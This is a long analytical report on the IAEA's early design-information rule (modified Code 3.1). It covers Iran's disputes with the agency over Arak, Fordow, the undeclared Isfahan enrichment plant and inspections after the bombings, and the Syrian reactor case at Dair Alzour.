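On 16 January 2016, Iran began provisionally applying its Additional Protocol, and the deal's nuclear limits took effect. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, wrote in its 2017 yearbook that both the safeguards agreement and the deal required Iran to follow the early-notice rule, including for plans to modify an existing plant.

For 15 years, other terms of the deal required Iran to enrich uranium only at Natanz and build no plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel. That left mainly new reactors, and perhaps new uranium conversion plants, for the early-notice rule to cover.

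At Arak, where Iran had turned inspectors away in 2007, the deal required more than Code 3.1 does. Iran agreed to remove the unfinished reactor's core vessel and rebuild the reactor to produce less plutonium. It also had to send the IAEA a new questionnaire and submit the final design to a commission of the deal's participants for endorsement. Under the early rule, the IAEA can examine a design and suggest changes, but nobody has to approve it. Iran's conduct in these years is therefore weak evidence that the early rule works on its own.

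### The halt in February 2021

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, and Iran accuses Britain, France and Germany of failing to meet their own commitments under it afterwards. In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law called the Strategic Action Plan to Lift Sanctions and Protect Iranian Nation's Interests. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments under the deal, including the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1.

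In a note that the IAEA circulated in September 2024, Iran said it had used its rights under paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal to stop applying modified Code 3.1. Iran describes the law its parliament passed as limiting the country to its obligations under the safeguards agreement. Iran had objected in 2007 that parliament never approved modified Code 3.1, and it could now cite an act of parliament for dropping it. But if the law ends only measures that go beyond the safeguards agreement, it doesn't settle whether modified Code 3.1 is one of them.

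The IAEA also lost more information than in 2007, because this time Iran dropped the Additional Protocol together with modified Code 3.1. Reports under the protocol might have pointed to a new plant before Iran declared it.

### What each side repeated

The IAEA's Director General answered in his quarterly reports to the Board. His May 2023 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, again called modified Code 3.1 a legal obligation that Iran could not change or suspend on its own.

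On 1 November 2023 Iran wrote to the IAEA that implementation of modified Code 3.1 "is suspended" and that the original Code 3.1 was now its "legal obligation". It repeated this in February 2024. The IAEA (2024) replied on 20 February that Iran had accepted the modified code in 2003 and that the JCPOA "has no legal effect" on Iran's duties under its safeguards agreement and subsidiary arrangements. In June 2024 the IAEA Board called on Iran to implement the modified code. Iran restated its position a week later, and the IAEA rejected it again in July.

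Iran's letters are hard to reconcile with its later claim, in June 2025, that the early rule is not a safeguards obligation. If the original Code 3.1 is a legal obligation, then the subsidiary arrangements can bind Iran, and the dispute is only about which version is in force. Iran can answer that the early rule bound it only through the deal, but that answer assumes its 2007 return to the old text was valid.

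The IAEA's argument also changed. In 2009 its Legal Adviser had doubted that keeping to the old timetable breached the safeguards agreement itself. By 2024 the IAEA was writing that Iran's decision to stop applying modified Code 3.1 was contrary to its obligations under Article 39 of that agreement, which says how the two sides can change the subsidiary arrangements. On this argument, Iran's breach was changing the rule without the IAEA's agreement rather than giving late notice, which avoids the Legal Adviser's doubt. The argument is better but incomplete, because Iran could say that an invalid change has no effect and that any breach would still consist of failing to provide information.

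Iran objected to being singled out as the only state in its position that was not applying the early rule. It replied in September 2024 that no other state had accepted inspections as intensive as those under the deal, although by then Iran had stopped most of the additional measures. Its figures for ordinary safeguards are more persuasive. In the June 2025 note that the IAEA circulated, Iran cited the agency's report for 2024, which covers 32 states without an Additional Protocol in force. Inspectors carried out 224 design verifications in those states, 144 of them in Iran. They were still checking the plants they knew about, and the dispute was over information on plants Iran had not yet built.

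### Did the deal help the IAEA's argument?

Iran's best argument from the deal is that it would not have needed to promise early notice if it already owed it. The main text of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), agreed by Iran and the E3/EU+3 (the six powers and the EU), also introduces the commitments as "voluntary measures". Annex I puts the early-notice rule under the same heading as the Additional Protocol, which Iran had never ratified.

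None of this is decisive. Iran had not applied the early rule for eight years, so a promise to resume was useful to the other side whether or not Iran was already bound by the rule. The phrase "voluntary measures" covers what both sides agreed to do, so it is weak evidence about Code 3.1 in particular. Iran was to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally and then seek its ratification, but the paragraph on the early rule, under the same heading, mentions neither step. That paragraph also refers to modified Code 3.1 as part of the subsidiary arrangement to Iran's agreement and doesn't call for an amendment, which the two sides would have needed to bring the early rule back if Iran had validly returned to the 1976 text. The negotiators may not have meant to settle the point, though, since wording that each side could read its own way probably made the deal easier to conclude.

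The IAEA could also argue that Iran accepted the early rule a second time. Paragraph 65 required Iran to notify the IAEA itself, not just the six powers. Even if Iran's return to the old rule in 2007 was valid, a notice that it would implement the early rule for as long as the safeguards agreement lasts looks like a new acceptance, much like the letter of February 2003. Iran would then have no more right to withdraw it alone than it had to withdraw the first. The strength of this argument depends on the notice's wording, since Iran might have tied it expressly to the deal.

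In its 2024 exchanges with Iran, the IAEA relied on the 2003 letter and treated the deal as legally irrelevant. That position is safer because a duty that came from the deal might end with it, but it leaves the IAEA with fewer arguments against anyone who thinks Iran's 2007 reversion took legal effect.

The deal also had a drawback for the IAEA because it ended the Security Council's 2010 order that Iran apply the early rule. No such order was in force when Iran stopped applying the rule in 2021. South Asian Voices calls the 2015 promise "an important win for the IAEA", and its wording did help the agency's claim that the duty had never lapsed. But the promise replaced the Council's order, which Iran had been ignoring, and after keeping the promise for five years Iran called it voluntary.

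### Reactors announced in public

In June 2023 Iran's atomic energy organisation indicated on its website that it had chosen sites for new power reactors and a new research reactor. The IAEA asked for preliminary design information, but Iran did not provide it.

That November Mohammad Eslami, the vice president who runs the organisation, said that workers would start digging the foundations of the main building of a reactor called the IR-360 "in the coming days". Satellite images showed excavation at the site in early December. The organisation's website also announced the start of construction of the "Iran Hormoz" nuclear power plants "by order of the president", and satellite images showed work there too. On 5 February 2024 the IAEA asked Iran for updated design information on the IR-360 and preliminary information on Iran Hormoz. The requests would make sense if the IR-360 is the reactor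 at Darkhovin, because Iran had already sent preliminary information on that reactor in 2009.

These cases are much easier to judge than Fordow, because Iran announced the decisions itself. The decision on Iran Hormoz included an order from the president. If digging counts as the start of construction, the early rule also required a completed questionnaire on the IR-360 by about early June 2023, six months before the excavators appeared. Under the 180-day rule, Iran would probably not have to submit anything for years. Iran told the IAEA that it would provide information on new facilities "in due time", nearly the phrase it had used about Fordow in 2009.

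In its September 2024 note, Iran said it had already given the IAEA "general information" about planned facilities, in good faith and following an understanding with the Director General. Iran could probably have given the first notice required by the early rule in a page or two per reactor. As with Darkhovin in 2007, Iran seems to have held back mainly because a formal notice would concede that the rule applied.

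The IAEA (2025) reported in February that it had received no early design information on any of the new reactors Iran had announced, and that this significantly obstructed its ability to verify their design. The immediate harm was limited, though, because the IAEA knew the reactors were coming and could watch the sites from above. The greater risk is that Iran builds a plant without announcing it, which the IAEA can't report until somebody finds it.

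### The linked cascades at Fordow

On 21 January 2023 inspectors made an unannounced visit to Fordow, which Iran had declared more than 13 years earlier. They found two cascades of IR-6 centrifuges, a newer and faster model, connected in a way "substantially different" from what Iran had declared, according to an IAEA report that AFP saw and TRENDS MENA described. The IAEA did not specify what had changed. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said the lack of notice was inconsistent with Iran's obligations and made timely detection harder.

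Such a change can raise the enrichment that a plant reaches. Samples that inspectors took at Fordow that month contained particles with up to 83.7 percent uranium-235, above the level Iran had declared for the plant. In March the IAEA told Iran that the data were not inconsistent with Iran's explanation for the particles and that the agency had no further questions.

The unreported change at Fordow is a different kind of failure from the missing reactor notices. The 180-day rule covers only new facilities, and Fordow had been enriching uranium for years. Iran had already given the IAEA a description of the plant, which was no longer accurate. Under Article 45 of the safeguards agreement, a state must report a change relevant to safeguards far enough ahead for the IAEA to adjust its procedures. Iran would have this duty even if it were right in the Code 3.1 dispute. Modified Code 3.1 also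 covers decisions to modify a plant, but it only requires earlier notice.

The inspectors found the change because they could enter Fordow without warning. They don't have the same chance at a site that Iran hasn't declared.

### The finding of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). Diplomats told AFP that China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against the resolution, which the United States, Britain, France and Germany had drafted (*UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'*, 2025).

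The resolution (IAEA, 2025) bases the finding on Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. The Director General had concluded that Iran failed to declare material and activities at three of them: Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The IAEA believes that Iran processed uranium ore at a pilot plant at Varamin between 1999 and 2003 and converted some of it into other compounds. Iran denies this and says the site was for extracting sodium sulphate and was not a nuclear "facility". If the IAEA is right, and the plant counts as a facility, Iran should have declared it even under the 180-day rule.

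The resolution mentions Code 3.1 twice, but not as part of the finding. In the preamble, the Board recalled that Iran had refused to implement the early rule, "contrary to the legal obligations that it had accepted in 2003", and had sent no design information on new and planned facilities. Later, the Board "underscores" Iran's legal obligation to apply the rule. The actions that the Board called essential and urgent all concerned the undeclared material and did not include applying Code 3.1.

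The preamble is still firmer than the Board's 2009 resolution on Fordow, which called the late notice "inconsistent" with the subsidiary arrangements. The Board probably left Code 3.1 out of the finding because it wasn't needed. Undeclared nuclear material breaches the safeguards agreement on any reading, and a finding based on Code 3.1 would have given Iran's supporters on the Board a legal argument to contest.

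After the vote, Iran's atomic energy organisation reportedly announced plans to open a new enrichment plant.

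## What is known about the Isfahan plant that Iran declared in June 2025?

The IAEA knows little about the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant beyond its name and the industrial site where Iran said it would be. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, and agreed to let inspectors visit. They planned to go on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. As of mid-November 2026, no inspector had seen the plant or its design.

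### Had Iran already built it?

Iran's letter to the IAEA and its public statements don't quite match. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran wrote that it "intends to establish" an enrichment plant at the Nuclear Reactors Fuel Company site in Isfahan. Iran also wrote that inspectors could examine the design information questionnaire at the facility, which suggests that a facility already existed.

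On the same day, Iran's foreign ministry and atomic energy organisation announced that Eslami had ordered the creation of a new plant in a secure location, according to IRNA's *Iran orders new enrichment plant in response to 'politically motivated' I.A.E.A. resolution* (2025). But a Reuters article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2025) reported that Iran had announced it had already built the plant and would soon equip it.

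The accounts would be consistent if Iran had finished a hall but not yet installed centrifuges. In March 2026, nine months after the declaration, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi still couldn't say whether this was the case. He told reporters that the plant was underground and might be "simply an empty hall", have concrete pads ready for centrifuges, or already have some machines in place (Dawn).

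Iran probably planned the Isfahan plant before 12 June and then presented it as retaliation. It had the questionnaire ready on the day it announced the order, so the design must already have been well advanced. The other measure Iran announced in response to the Board, replacing old centrifuges at Fordow with IR-6 machines, was a plan it had already declared to the IAEA in November 2022.

### How the two rules apply

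Iran may well have been on time under the 180-day rule. Its notice was early enough if it didn't plan to bring uranium into the plant before 9 December 2025, 180 days after 12 June. Iran's promise to equip the plant "soon" makes this a close call, though installing centrifuges takes time. Iran also offered to let the IAEA read the questionnaire at the plant instead of sending it to Vienna, which the safeguards agreement allows for sensitive documents.

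Under the early rule, Iran's notice was on time only if the decision to build was new. If Iran decided on 12 June, it gave notice the same day and would have met the rule by waiting until 9 December to start construction. If it had already built the hall, it had missed both the first notice and the questionnaire due before construction. Iran's letter, as the IAEA quotes it, gives no date for the decision. By Iran's own account, the Fordow plant had been under construction for about two years when inspectors first saw it, and it was still unfinished. If the Isfahan hall was already built, a similar pace would put the decision in 2023 or earlier.

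Iran stopped applying the early-notice rule in February 2021. If it decided on the Isfahan plant before then, its declaration was late even by its own reading of its duties. As at Fordow, the age of the tunnel wouldn't show when Iran decided to put centrifuges in it.

The bombing made the difference between the rules matter much more. The IAEA had one day between Iran's declaration under the 180-day rule and the bombing. Under the early rule, it would probably have known the plant's location and capacity before June 2025 and could have visited during construction.

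### What inspectors could reach after the bombing

The IAEA stopped its inspections on 13 June, with Iran's agreement. By the end of the month it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On the first day of the attacks, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi wrote that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a safeguarded facility.

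On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's top security body, decided that certain conditions had been met. In August Iran proposed a new arrangement under which the IAEA would request inspections of undamaged facilities case by case. For damaged facilities, Iran would send a report within a month of the deal, and the two sides would then negotiate access. The IAEA answered that any arrangement had to stay within the existing safeguards agreement.

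Grossi and Araghchi signed a compromise in Cairo on 9 September 2025 that set procedures for inspections at all declared facilities. Iran agreed to report on the damaged ones "at the earliest possible time". The IAEA then notified Iran of inspections at four undamaged facilities in Tehran and of seven inspections in Isfahan. Iran at first let inspectors into only a research reactor in Tehran, then opened three more facilities there after a written reminder. On 11 November Iran wrote that any cooperation depended on its own Security Council, even though the Cairo agreement was supposed to settle the procedures.

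The Cairo agreement lasted ten weeks. On 20 November 2025 the Board passed a resolution asking Grossi to report on Iran's uranium stockpile and centrifuges, and Iran ended the agreement the same day. Araghchi said the resolution had "disrupted the process of interactions and cooperation", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran had not sent the promised report on the damaged facilities.

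Iran did not shut the inspectors out entirely, and some access continued until the next war:

| Period | Facilities that inspectors could visit |
|---|---|
| 13 June to late August 2025 | None |
| Late August to mid-November 2025 | The three units at the Bushehr power plant and four facilities in Tehran |
| Mid-November 2025 to February 2026 | The other undamaged facilities, except the Karun power plant, which was at an early stage of construction |
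| 28 February to the end of May 2026 | None |
| June to November 2026 | Bushehr only |

On 6 February 2026 the IAEA asked again to see the Isfahan plant. Iran refused, saying it had been attacked. The IAEA reported on 27 February that it had offered on 18 February to read the questionnaire elsewhere, such as at the atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran. Iran had not accepted the offer when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the IAEA stopped its inspections for a second time.

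Inspectors returned to Bushehr from 1 to 3 June and again from 12 to 15 September. Iran's foreign ministry said they also visited in early November, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). The newspaper adds that the IAEA had been inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025. Bushehr is the least worrying site on the list because it runs on Russian fuel enriched to only about 4.5 percent.

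### The report of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 Grossi sent the Board a confidential report that Reuters saw. According to the Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail (2026), the IAEA didn't know the Isfahan plant's exact location, its status or whether it held nuclear material, and was "increasingly concerned" that Iran had not allowed it to inspect the plant or see the design.

The IAEA has some idea of where the plant is. Iran's letter names the fuel company's site, Grossi has said the plant is underground, and diplomats told Reuters they believe it is in the tunnel complex at Isfahan. But a senior diplomat said its location was still unknown. A company site can cover many buildings, and the IAEA can't tell whether the plant is in a particular tunnel without going there.

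Iran also used the tunnels to store enriched uranium from four other declared facilities. Just before the June 2025 attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, and Grossi said in March 2026 that he believed a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in the complex. By the standard formula for enrichment work, reaching 60 percent takes about 99 percent of the effort needed to reach 90 percent, so a small plant could do the rest. If the plant is in the same complex, Iran could move the uranium to it without a truck appearing in satellite images.

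None of this shows that Iran has a working plant at Isfahan. In October Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the facilities damaged in either war, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. But he was relying largely on satellite images, which are much less useful for an underground hall. In early February 2026 the images showed regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance, so the IAEA asked to check the complex. Iran could have been moving uranium, clearing rubble or protecting the entrance.

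The IAEA aims to detect within one month the diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. By November 2026 it had not checked Iran's stock for 17 months, so it could not rule out diversion.

At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran to let inspectors return and accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible for the disruption reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). A few days earlier, Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi had said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions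 were met.

### Did declaring sites expose them to attack?

Iran argues that it opened its sites to inspectors and that Israel and the United States bombed them anyway. In June 2025 it wrote to the UN that Israel had struck the Arak reactor although it was under full IAEA monitoring (United Nations, 2025). It made the same complaint to the IAEA about Isfahan. In February 2026 Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while the threats continued. Araghchi has pointed out that the attacks came less than 24 hours after the Board's June 2025 resolution, according to the Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*.

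The attacks show that declaring a site doesn't protect it. Grossi reminded the Board on 13 June 2025 that the IAEA's General Conference had called armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of international law, but the bombing continued for another eleven days. In March and April 2026 Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site, and the IAEA saw damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor.

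It is harder to show that declaring a site causes an attack on it. Of the 21 declared facilities whose condition the IAEA could assess after June 2025, eight were damaged: the three enrichment plants, four plants that process uranium or make fuel, and the unfinished reactor at Arak. These seem to be the ones most useful for a weapons programme, and nearly all the declared reactors and laboratories escaped damage. The attackers also hit workshops that made centrifuge parts. Iran's safeguards agreement doesn't require it to declare these workshops, although the IAEA had monitored some of them under the 2015 deal.

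Keeping a site secret doesn't seem to protect it much either. In September 2026 President Donald Trump said he was ready to strike Pickaxe, a fortified underground site near Natanz, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua's summary of a Bloomberg report. Pickaxe is not on the IAEA's list of declared facilities.

The Isfahan plant is weak support for Iran's position. Iran declared it a day before the bombing, too late to have shaped the plan of attack, and named only the site, which already had other declared facilities.

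Iran has a better argument about design details and about the damaged plants. The layout of a hall or the position of its ventilation shafts could help an attacker aim a bomb, and a report on which centrifuges survived and where the uranium is now would show the attackers what they had missed. Iran has reason to worry about where such documents go. In May 2025 two inspectors took some pages of the Fordow questionnaire back to Vienna by mistake. The IAEA returned them and said that they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security, but Iran barred both inspectors.

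The IAEA maintains that Iran's duty to cooperate can't depend on other governments ending their threats. Grossi wrote this to Iran in February 2026, citing Article 3 of the safeguards agreement. Without this rule, any state under threat could suspend inspections for as long as the threat lasted. The IAEA has also called the attacks an "unprecedented situation" and offered to adapt its procedures to Iran's security concerns. In November 2026 Grossi suggested "incremental steps" that might lead back to normal inspections, according to The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog increasingly concerned about Iran enrichment plant, report says* (2026).

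I find the offer to read the questionnaire in Tehran the hardest thing for Iran to explain away, because it would have kept inspectors off a bombed site and the papers inside Iran. Iran also lets inspectors into Bushehr, which has also been attacked, so danger to inspectors can't be the whole reason for keeping them out of Isfahan. Iran may be protecting what is left of its enrichment programme from another attack, or withholding access as a bargaining tool. LB.ua reports Grossi as saying in September that Iran was refusing to cooperate until it had a wider political agreement. Both motives could be present, and the public record doesn't show which matters more.

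### What the declaration is worth

The declaration is still useful because the IAEA now counts the Isfahan plant among Iran's 22 declared facilities. The Board can ask about it by name, and Iran can't later deny having planned it. Iran also has to let the IAEA verify the design under Article 48, whichever version of Code 3.1 applies. Without the declaration, the IAEA would have had only rumours or a government's intelligence.

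But the IAEA needs more than a plant's name to safeguard it. Without the layout, it can't plan measurements, cameras or seals. It has no record of the plant's original condition, so when inspectors get in, they won't be able to tell what Iran has removed or rebuilt since June 2025. The IAEA also can't confirm Iran's claim that attackers hit the plant.

Iran's first letter about Fordow, in 2009, gave just as little detail, but inspectors entered the plant about five weeks later and could then describe it to the Board.

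A bare declaration may help Iran more than it helps the IAEA. If somebody finds centrifuges at Isfahan, Iran can answer that it declared the plant in June 2025, within the deadline that it recognises. That answer would have been much weaker if inspectors had been able to record what was there on 13 June. Iran had agreed to that visit, and Israel's attack prevented it. But since February 2026, Iran has not answered a request that it could have met by making a document available in Tehran.

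## Has the early rule worked in other countries?

Most states now accept the early rule, and it gives the IAEA years to prepare for plants that governments build openly. It helps much less when a government wants to hide a plant. Syria secretly built a reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. The rule gave the Board a legal basis for finding Syria in non-compliance in 2011, but the IAEA could not settle its questions until 2026, after the government that built the reactor had fallen.

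### How many states have accepted it

Nobody has published a list of when each state changed its subsidiary arrangements, so it is hard to say how fast the rule spread after 1992. Iran accepted it eleven years later, in 2003, and was probably the last state with a large nuclear programme to do so. The IAEA said in 2012 that Iran was the only such state not applying the rule, but this doesn't prove that Iran was the last to accept it, because another state could have accepted between 2003 and 2012.

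By a rough count based on figures that the IAEA's Legal Adviser gave in March 2009, fewer than 100 states, or about half of the non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT, could have been under the early rule. Rosenthal and colleagues put the number of non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty at 186 that month, of which 159 had concluded safeguards agreements. The other 27 are the states that the Legal Adviser said had no agreement in force. More than 60 of the 159 had small quantities protocols in the old standard form, so the count leaves them out too.

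Under the old protocols, which kept something close to the 180-day rule, a state only had to tell the IAEA about a new facility six months before nuclear material arrived. In September 2005 the Board stopped approving the old text. The new version requires notice as soon as the state decides to build, but as with the 1992 rule, each state that already had a protocol had to agree to the change. More than three years later, over 60 had not agreed.

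| | March 2009 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| NPT members with no safeguards agreement in force | 27 | A handful |
| States with an old small quantities protocol | More than 60 | 15 |
| States that could be under the early rule | Fewer than 100 | About 167 |

The 2024 column starts from the 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards that year. Eight of these, the five nuclear-weapon states plus India, Israel and Pakistan, have other kinds of agreement. Subtracting them and the 15 with old protocols leaves 167. This assumes that every other state has accepted the early rule, which the Legal Adviser implied but didn't say. The total includes Iran, which the IAEA also counts.

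The number of old protocols has kept falling. The IAEA reports that in the year to June 2025, Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia changed theirs, and Saudi Arabia rescinded its own. Saudi Arabia's was the most important change, because it has been building its first research reactor in Riyadh. Most states still outside the rule have no nuclear plants, so the IAEA probably loses little early notice from them.

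### What early notice does for a first power reactor

In December 2009, the United Arab Emirates chose a South Korean group to build its first nuclear power station. It began construction at Barakah in July 2012 and planned to start the first reactor in 2017. Under the 180-day rule, the IAEA might not have received a questionnaire until about 2016. Under the early rule, preliminary information was due by December 2009 and a questionnaire based on the construction plans by January 2012. The reactor did not start until 2020, so the deadline under the 180-day rule could have slipped as well.

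The IAEA can use those years to fit its equipment into the design. Fuel for a power reactor comes in assemblies, which are bundles of sealed rods, so inspectors count them instead of weighing material. Used assemblies contain plutonium and go into a cooling pond. The IAEA needs to know that nobody has replaced one with a dummy. It therefore wants seals on the reactor and cameras with a clear view of the pond and of the route by which heavy transport casks leave the building.

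All this needs mounting points, a reliable power supply and cable routes, some of them through the thick concrete wall around the reactor. Adding a cable route to a drawing is much cheaper than cutting one through a finished wall, which may also need the safety regulator's approval.

Early notice also helps with money and staff. The IAEA plans its budget in two-year cycles, so a plant it learns about only 180 days ahead may fall in a period whose budget governments have already agreed. A country with no earlier reactor also needs time to set up an office that can account for nuclear material, train staff, and agree on an attachment to its subsidiary arrangements for the new plant.

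These benefits are fairly small for a common type of reactor, because the IAEA already knows where its cameras should go. They are larger for a facility such as a new kind of enrichment plant, where the IAEA may have to develop a way to measure the material. A cooperative government might also provide the information without the rule, as some did before 1992. For these states, the rule mostly adds a fixed timetable to what was already good practice.

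### Ten-year plans

The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA information that covers a longer period in less detail. A state with a protocol in force must describe its general plans for developing its nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years, including research, once the responsible authorities have approved them, and must update the description every year.

For example, a government might plan two reactors and a fuel factory for the 2030s. It would report them in its ten-year plan under the protocol, perhaps in a few lines, and then have to submit preliminary design information for each plant when it decided to build it. The ten-year plan does not include a layout for inspectors to verify, but the IAEA can compare it with the design information and ask why a plant was missing from the plan. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the protocol also lets the IAEA seek access when it finds an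 inconsistency.

Both duties depend on an official decision, so a government that keeps a project secret can leave it out of both reports. Not every state has a protocol. Rosenthal and colleagues list six non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT that had more than one nuclear facility but no protocol in force in March 2009: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. In those states, the early rule was the IAEA's main source of advance notice. By the end of 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force, but Syria still did not.

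### The building at Dair Alzour

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Syria had cleared and levelled the site by the end of October. The United States published its intelligence on the building in April 2008, and the IAEA visited in June, its only visit in that period.

The IAEA concluded in a May 2011 report by the Director General, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic*, that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. The building's dimensions were close to those of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which uses natural uranium fuel and graphite and produces about 25 megawatts of heat. Images from two governments, taken soon after the bombing, showed what looked like a radiation shield, a containment structure and a pond for used fuel. A radar image that the IAEA bought was consistent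 with them.

The water supply is probably the best evidence. Pumps on the river could deliver enough water to carry away 25 megawatts of heat, and a pipe ran from the building back to the river downstream. Syria said the pumps supplied a civilian water treatment plant about five kilometres away. But they weren't connected to that plant until after the bombing, when Syria removed part of the return pipe and laid a new pipe to connect them.

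Other evidence was weaker. Inspectors found particles of processed natural uranium, which Syria said came from the Israeli munitions. The IAEA thought this unlikely, given the particles' form and distribution, but it couldn't establish their source. It also found graphite particles, but they were too small to test for the purity that a reactor needs. Syria had also bought large quantities of barite, which makes concrete better at blocking radiation. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the bombing.

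Syria maintained that the building was a military site related to missiles. It said the area lacked the electricity and treated water a reactor would need, and that it owed the IAEA no more information because the site was military and non-nuclear. The IAEA replied that safeguards agreements contain no exemption for military sites, and offered to protect sensitive information. Syria did not discuss the site in substance after the June 2008 visit.

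### The finding of June 2011

On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Chaim Braun, a Stanford researcher, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International in 2011 that no Arab member voted against the finding, with the United Arab Emirates voting in favour and Jordan and Tunisia abstaining.

The Board based the finding on Code 3.1. In its resolution, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the Board found that Syria's undeclared construction and failure to provide design information were "a breach of Articles 41 and 42" of its safeguards agreement. That is stronger than the Board's wording on Fordow, where it called late notice inconsistent only with the subsidiary arrangements. It also goes further than the IAEA's Legal Adviser, who doubted in 2009 that following the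 180-day rule breached the agreement itself.

The cases differ enough to explain this. The Legal Adviser was considering a state that supplies design information on the old timetable. Syria hadn't claimed to be following any timetable, since it denied that the building was nuclear. So the finding doesn't settle the legal dispute with Iran, but it shows that the Board was willing to treat a failure under Code 3.1 as a breach of a safeguards agreement.

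The resolution doesn't specify which version of Code 3.1 bound Syria, but it treats the undeclared construction as the breach, which fits the early rule much better than the old one. Braun also describes the duty as starting when Syria decided to build.

The early rule made a practical difference because, according to the IAEA's information, no nuclear material had entered the reactor. Under the 180-day rule, the Board would have had to show that Syria planned to bring in fuel within about six months of the bombing. Syria could have named a later date, and since the destroyed reactor would never receive fuel, the deadline would never have come. Under the early rule, Syria's duty to notify the IAEA began by about 2001, when US officials believed construction started, and the bombing couldn't cancel it.

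But Syria's clear breach did not get inspectors back into its sites. The Security Council never adopted a resolution on the reactor, and Russia and China could have vetoed one. The IAEA had the right to ask for a special inspection but didn't. According to Braun, the Secretariat worried that a poor result would devalue special inspections, while a damaging one might cause political trouble within Syria and in its peace talks with Israel.

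### What Syria revealed in 2026

The IAEA began to make progress in 2024, when it took samples at three places it believed were connected to the reactor. It found many particles of processed natural uranium at one of them, according to Arms Control Today (2025). Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad that December, and in June 2025 the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, agreed to give inspectors unrestricted access.

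On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the IAEA about a site that it had never declared. Inspectors went there in August and found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Grossi said they had to "tear down walls" to reach it (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). *UAEA, Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı*, in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, lists 8,808 fuel rods weighing about 55 tonnes, and 18 tonnes of scrap and waste. At Dair Alzour, excavation uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor.

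On 1 September the IAEA concluded that the Assad government should have declared the reactor, the plant that made its fuel and the fuel store. Syria had by then supplied design information for all three (Murphy 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). The fuel plant and the store held nuclear material, so Syria would have broken even the 180-day rule by not declaring them. But the Board didn't know about that evidence in 2011, when it based its finding on the reactor building alone.

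On 9 September the Board ended the finding of non-compliance against Syria, with no votes against. The *Statement by the Nordic and Baltic States* (Denmark's foreign ministry, 2026) mentions samples that the IAEA hasn't finished analysing, and Farrey (2026), in the *UK Statement to the September 2026 IAEA Board of Governors*, asked for more information on where the material came from. Both urged Syria to bring an Additional Protocol into force. Grossi called the reactor "almost completed" and well suited to making weapons material, but said the former government's intentions "cannot be judged".

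Iran objected at the same meeting to how the IAEA had handled the case between 2008 and 2011. Its delegation argued that the agency shouldn't rest its conclusions solely on satellite images, inference and information from third parties (Iran's foreign ministry, *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026). In Syria the IAEA also had its own samples and its inspectors' observations of the pumps, and the excavation has since supported its conclusion. Iran has a stronger argument that the bombing made verification harder. The IAEA itself expressed regret in 2011 that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts.

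### Does the rule catch anyone?

Declarations did not reveal any of the best-known hidden plants. An Iranian opposition group exposed Natanz, Western intelligence services found Fordow, and Israel found the Syrian reactor. Israel may also have already known about the uranium that Syria reported in 2026. According to Axios' *U.S. brokers secret deal on clandestine Syrian nuclear site* (2026), Israel had spent two years watching "Site 99", where it believed Assad's government had stored material from the reactor project. A government that wants a secret plant will not report it, whatever the deadline, which raises the question of what an earlier deadline adds.

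Defenders of the rule reply that it makes secret construction itself a breach, so a government can't argue, as Iran did over Natanz in 2003, that the deadline for reporting the site hasn't come yet.

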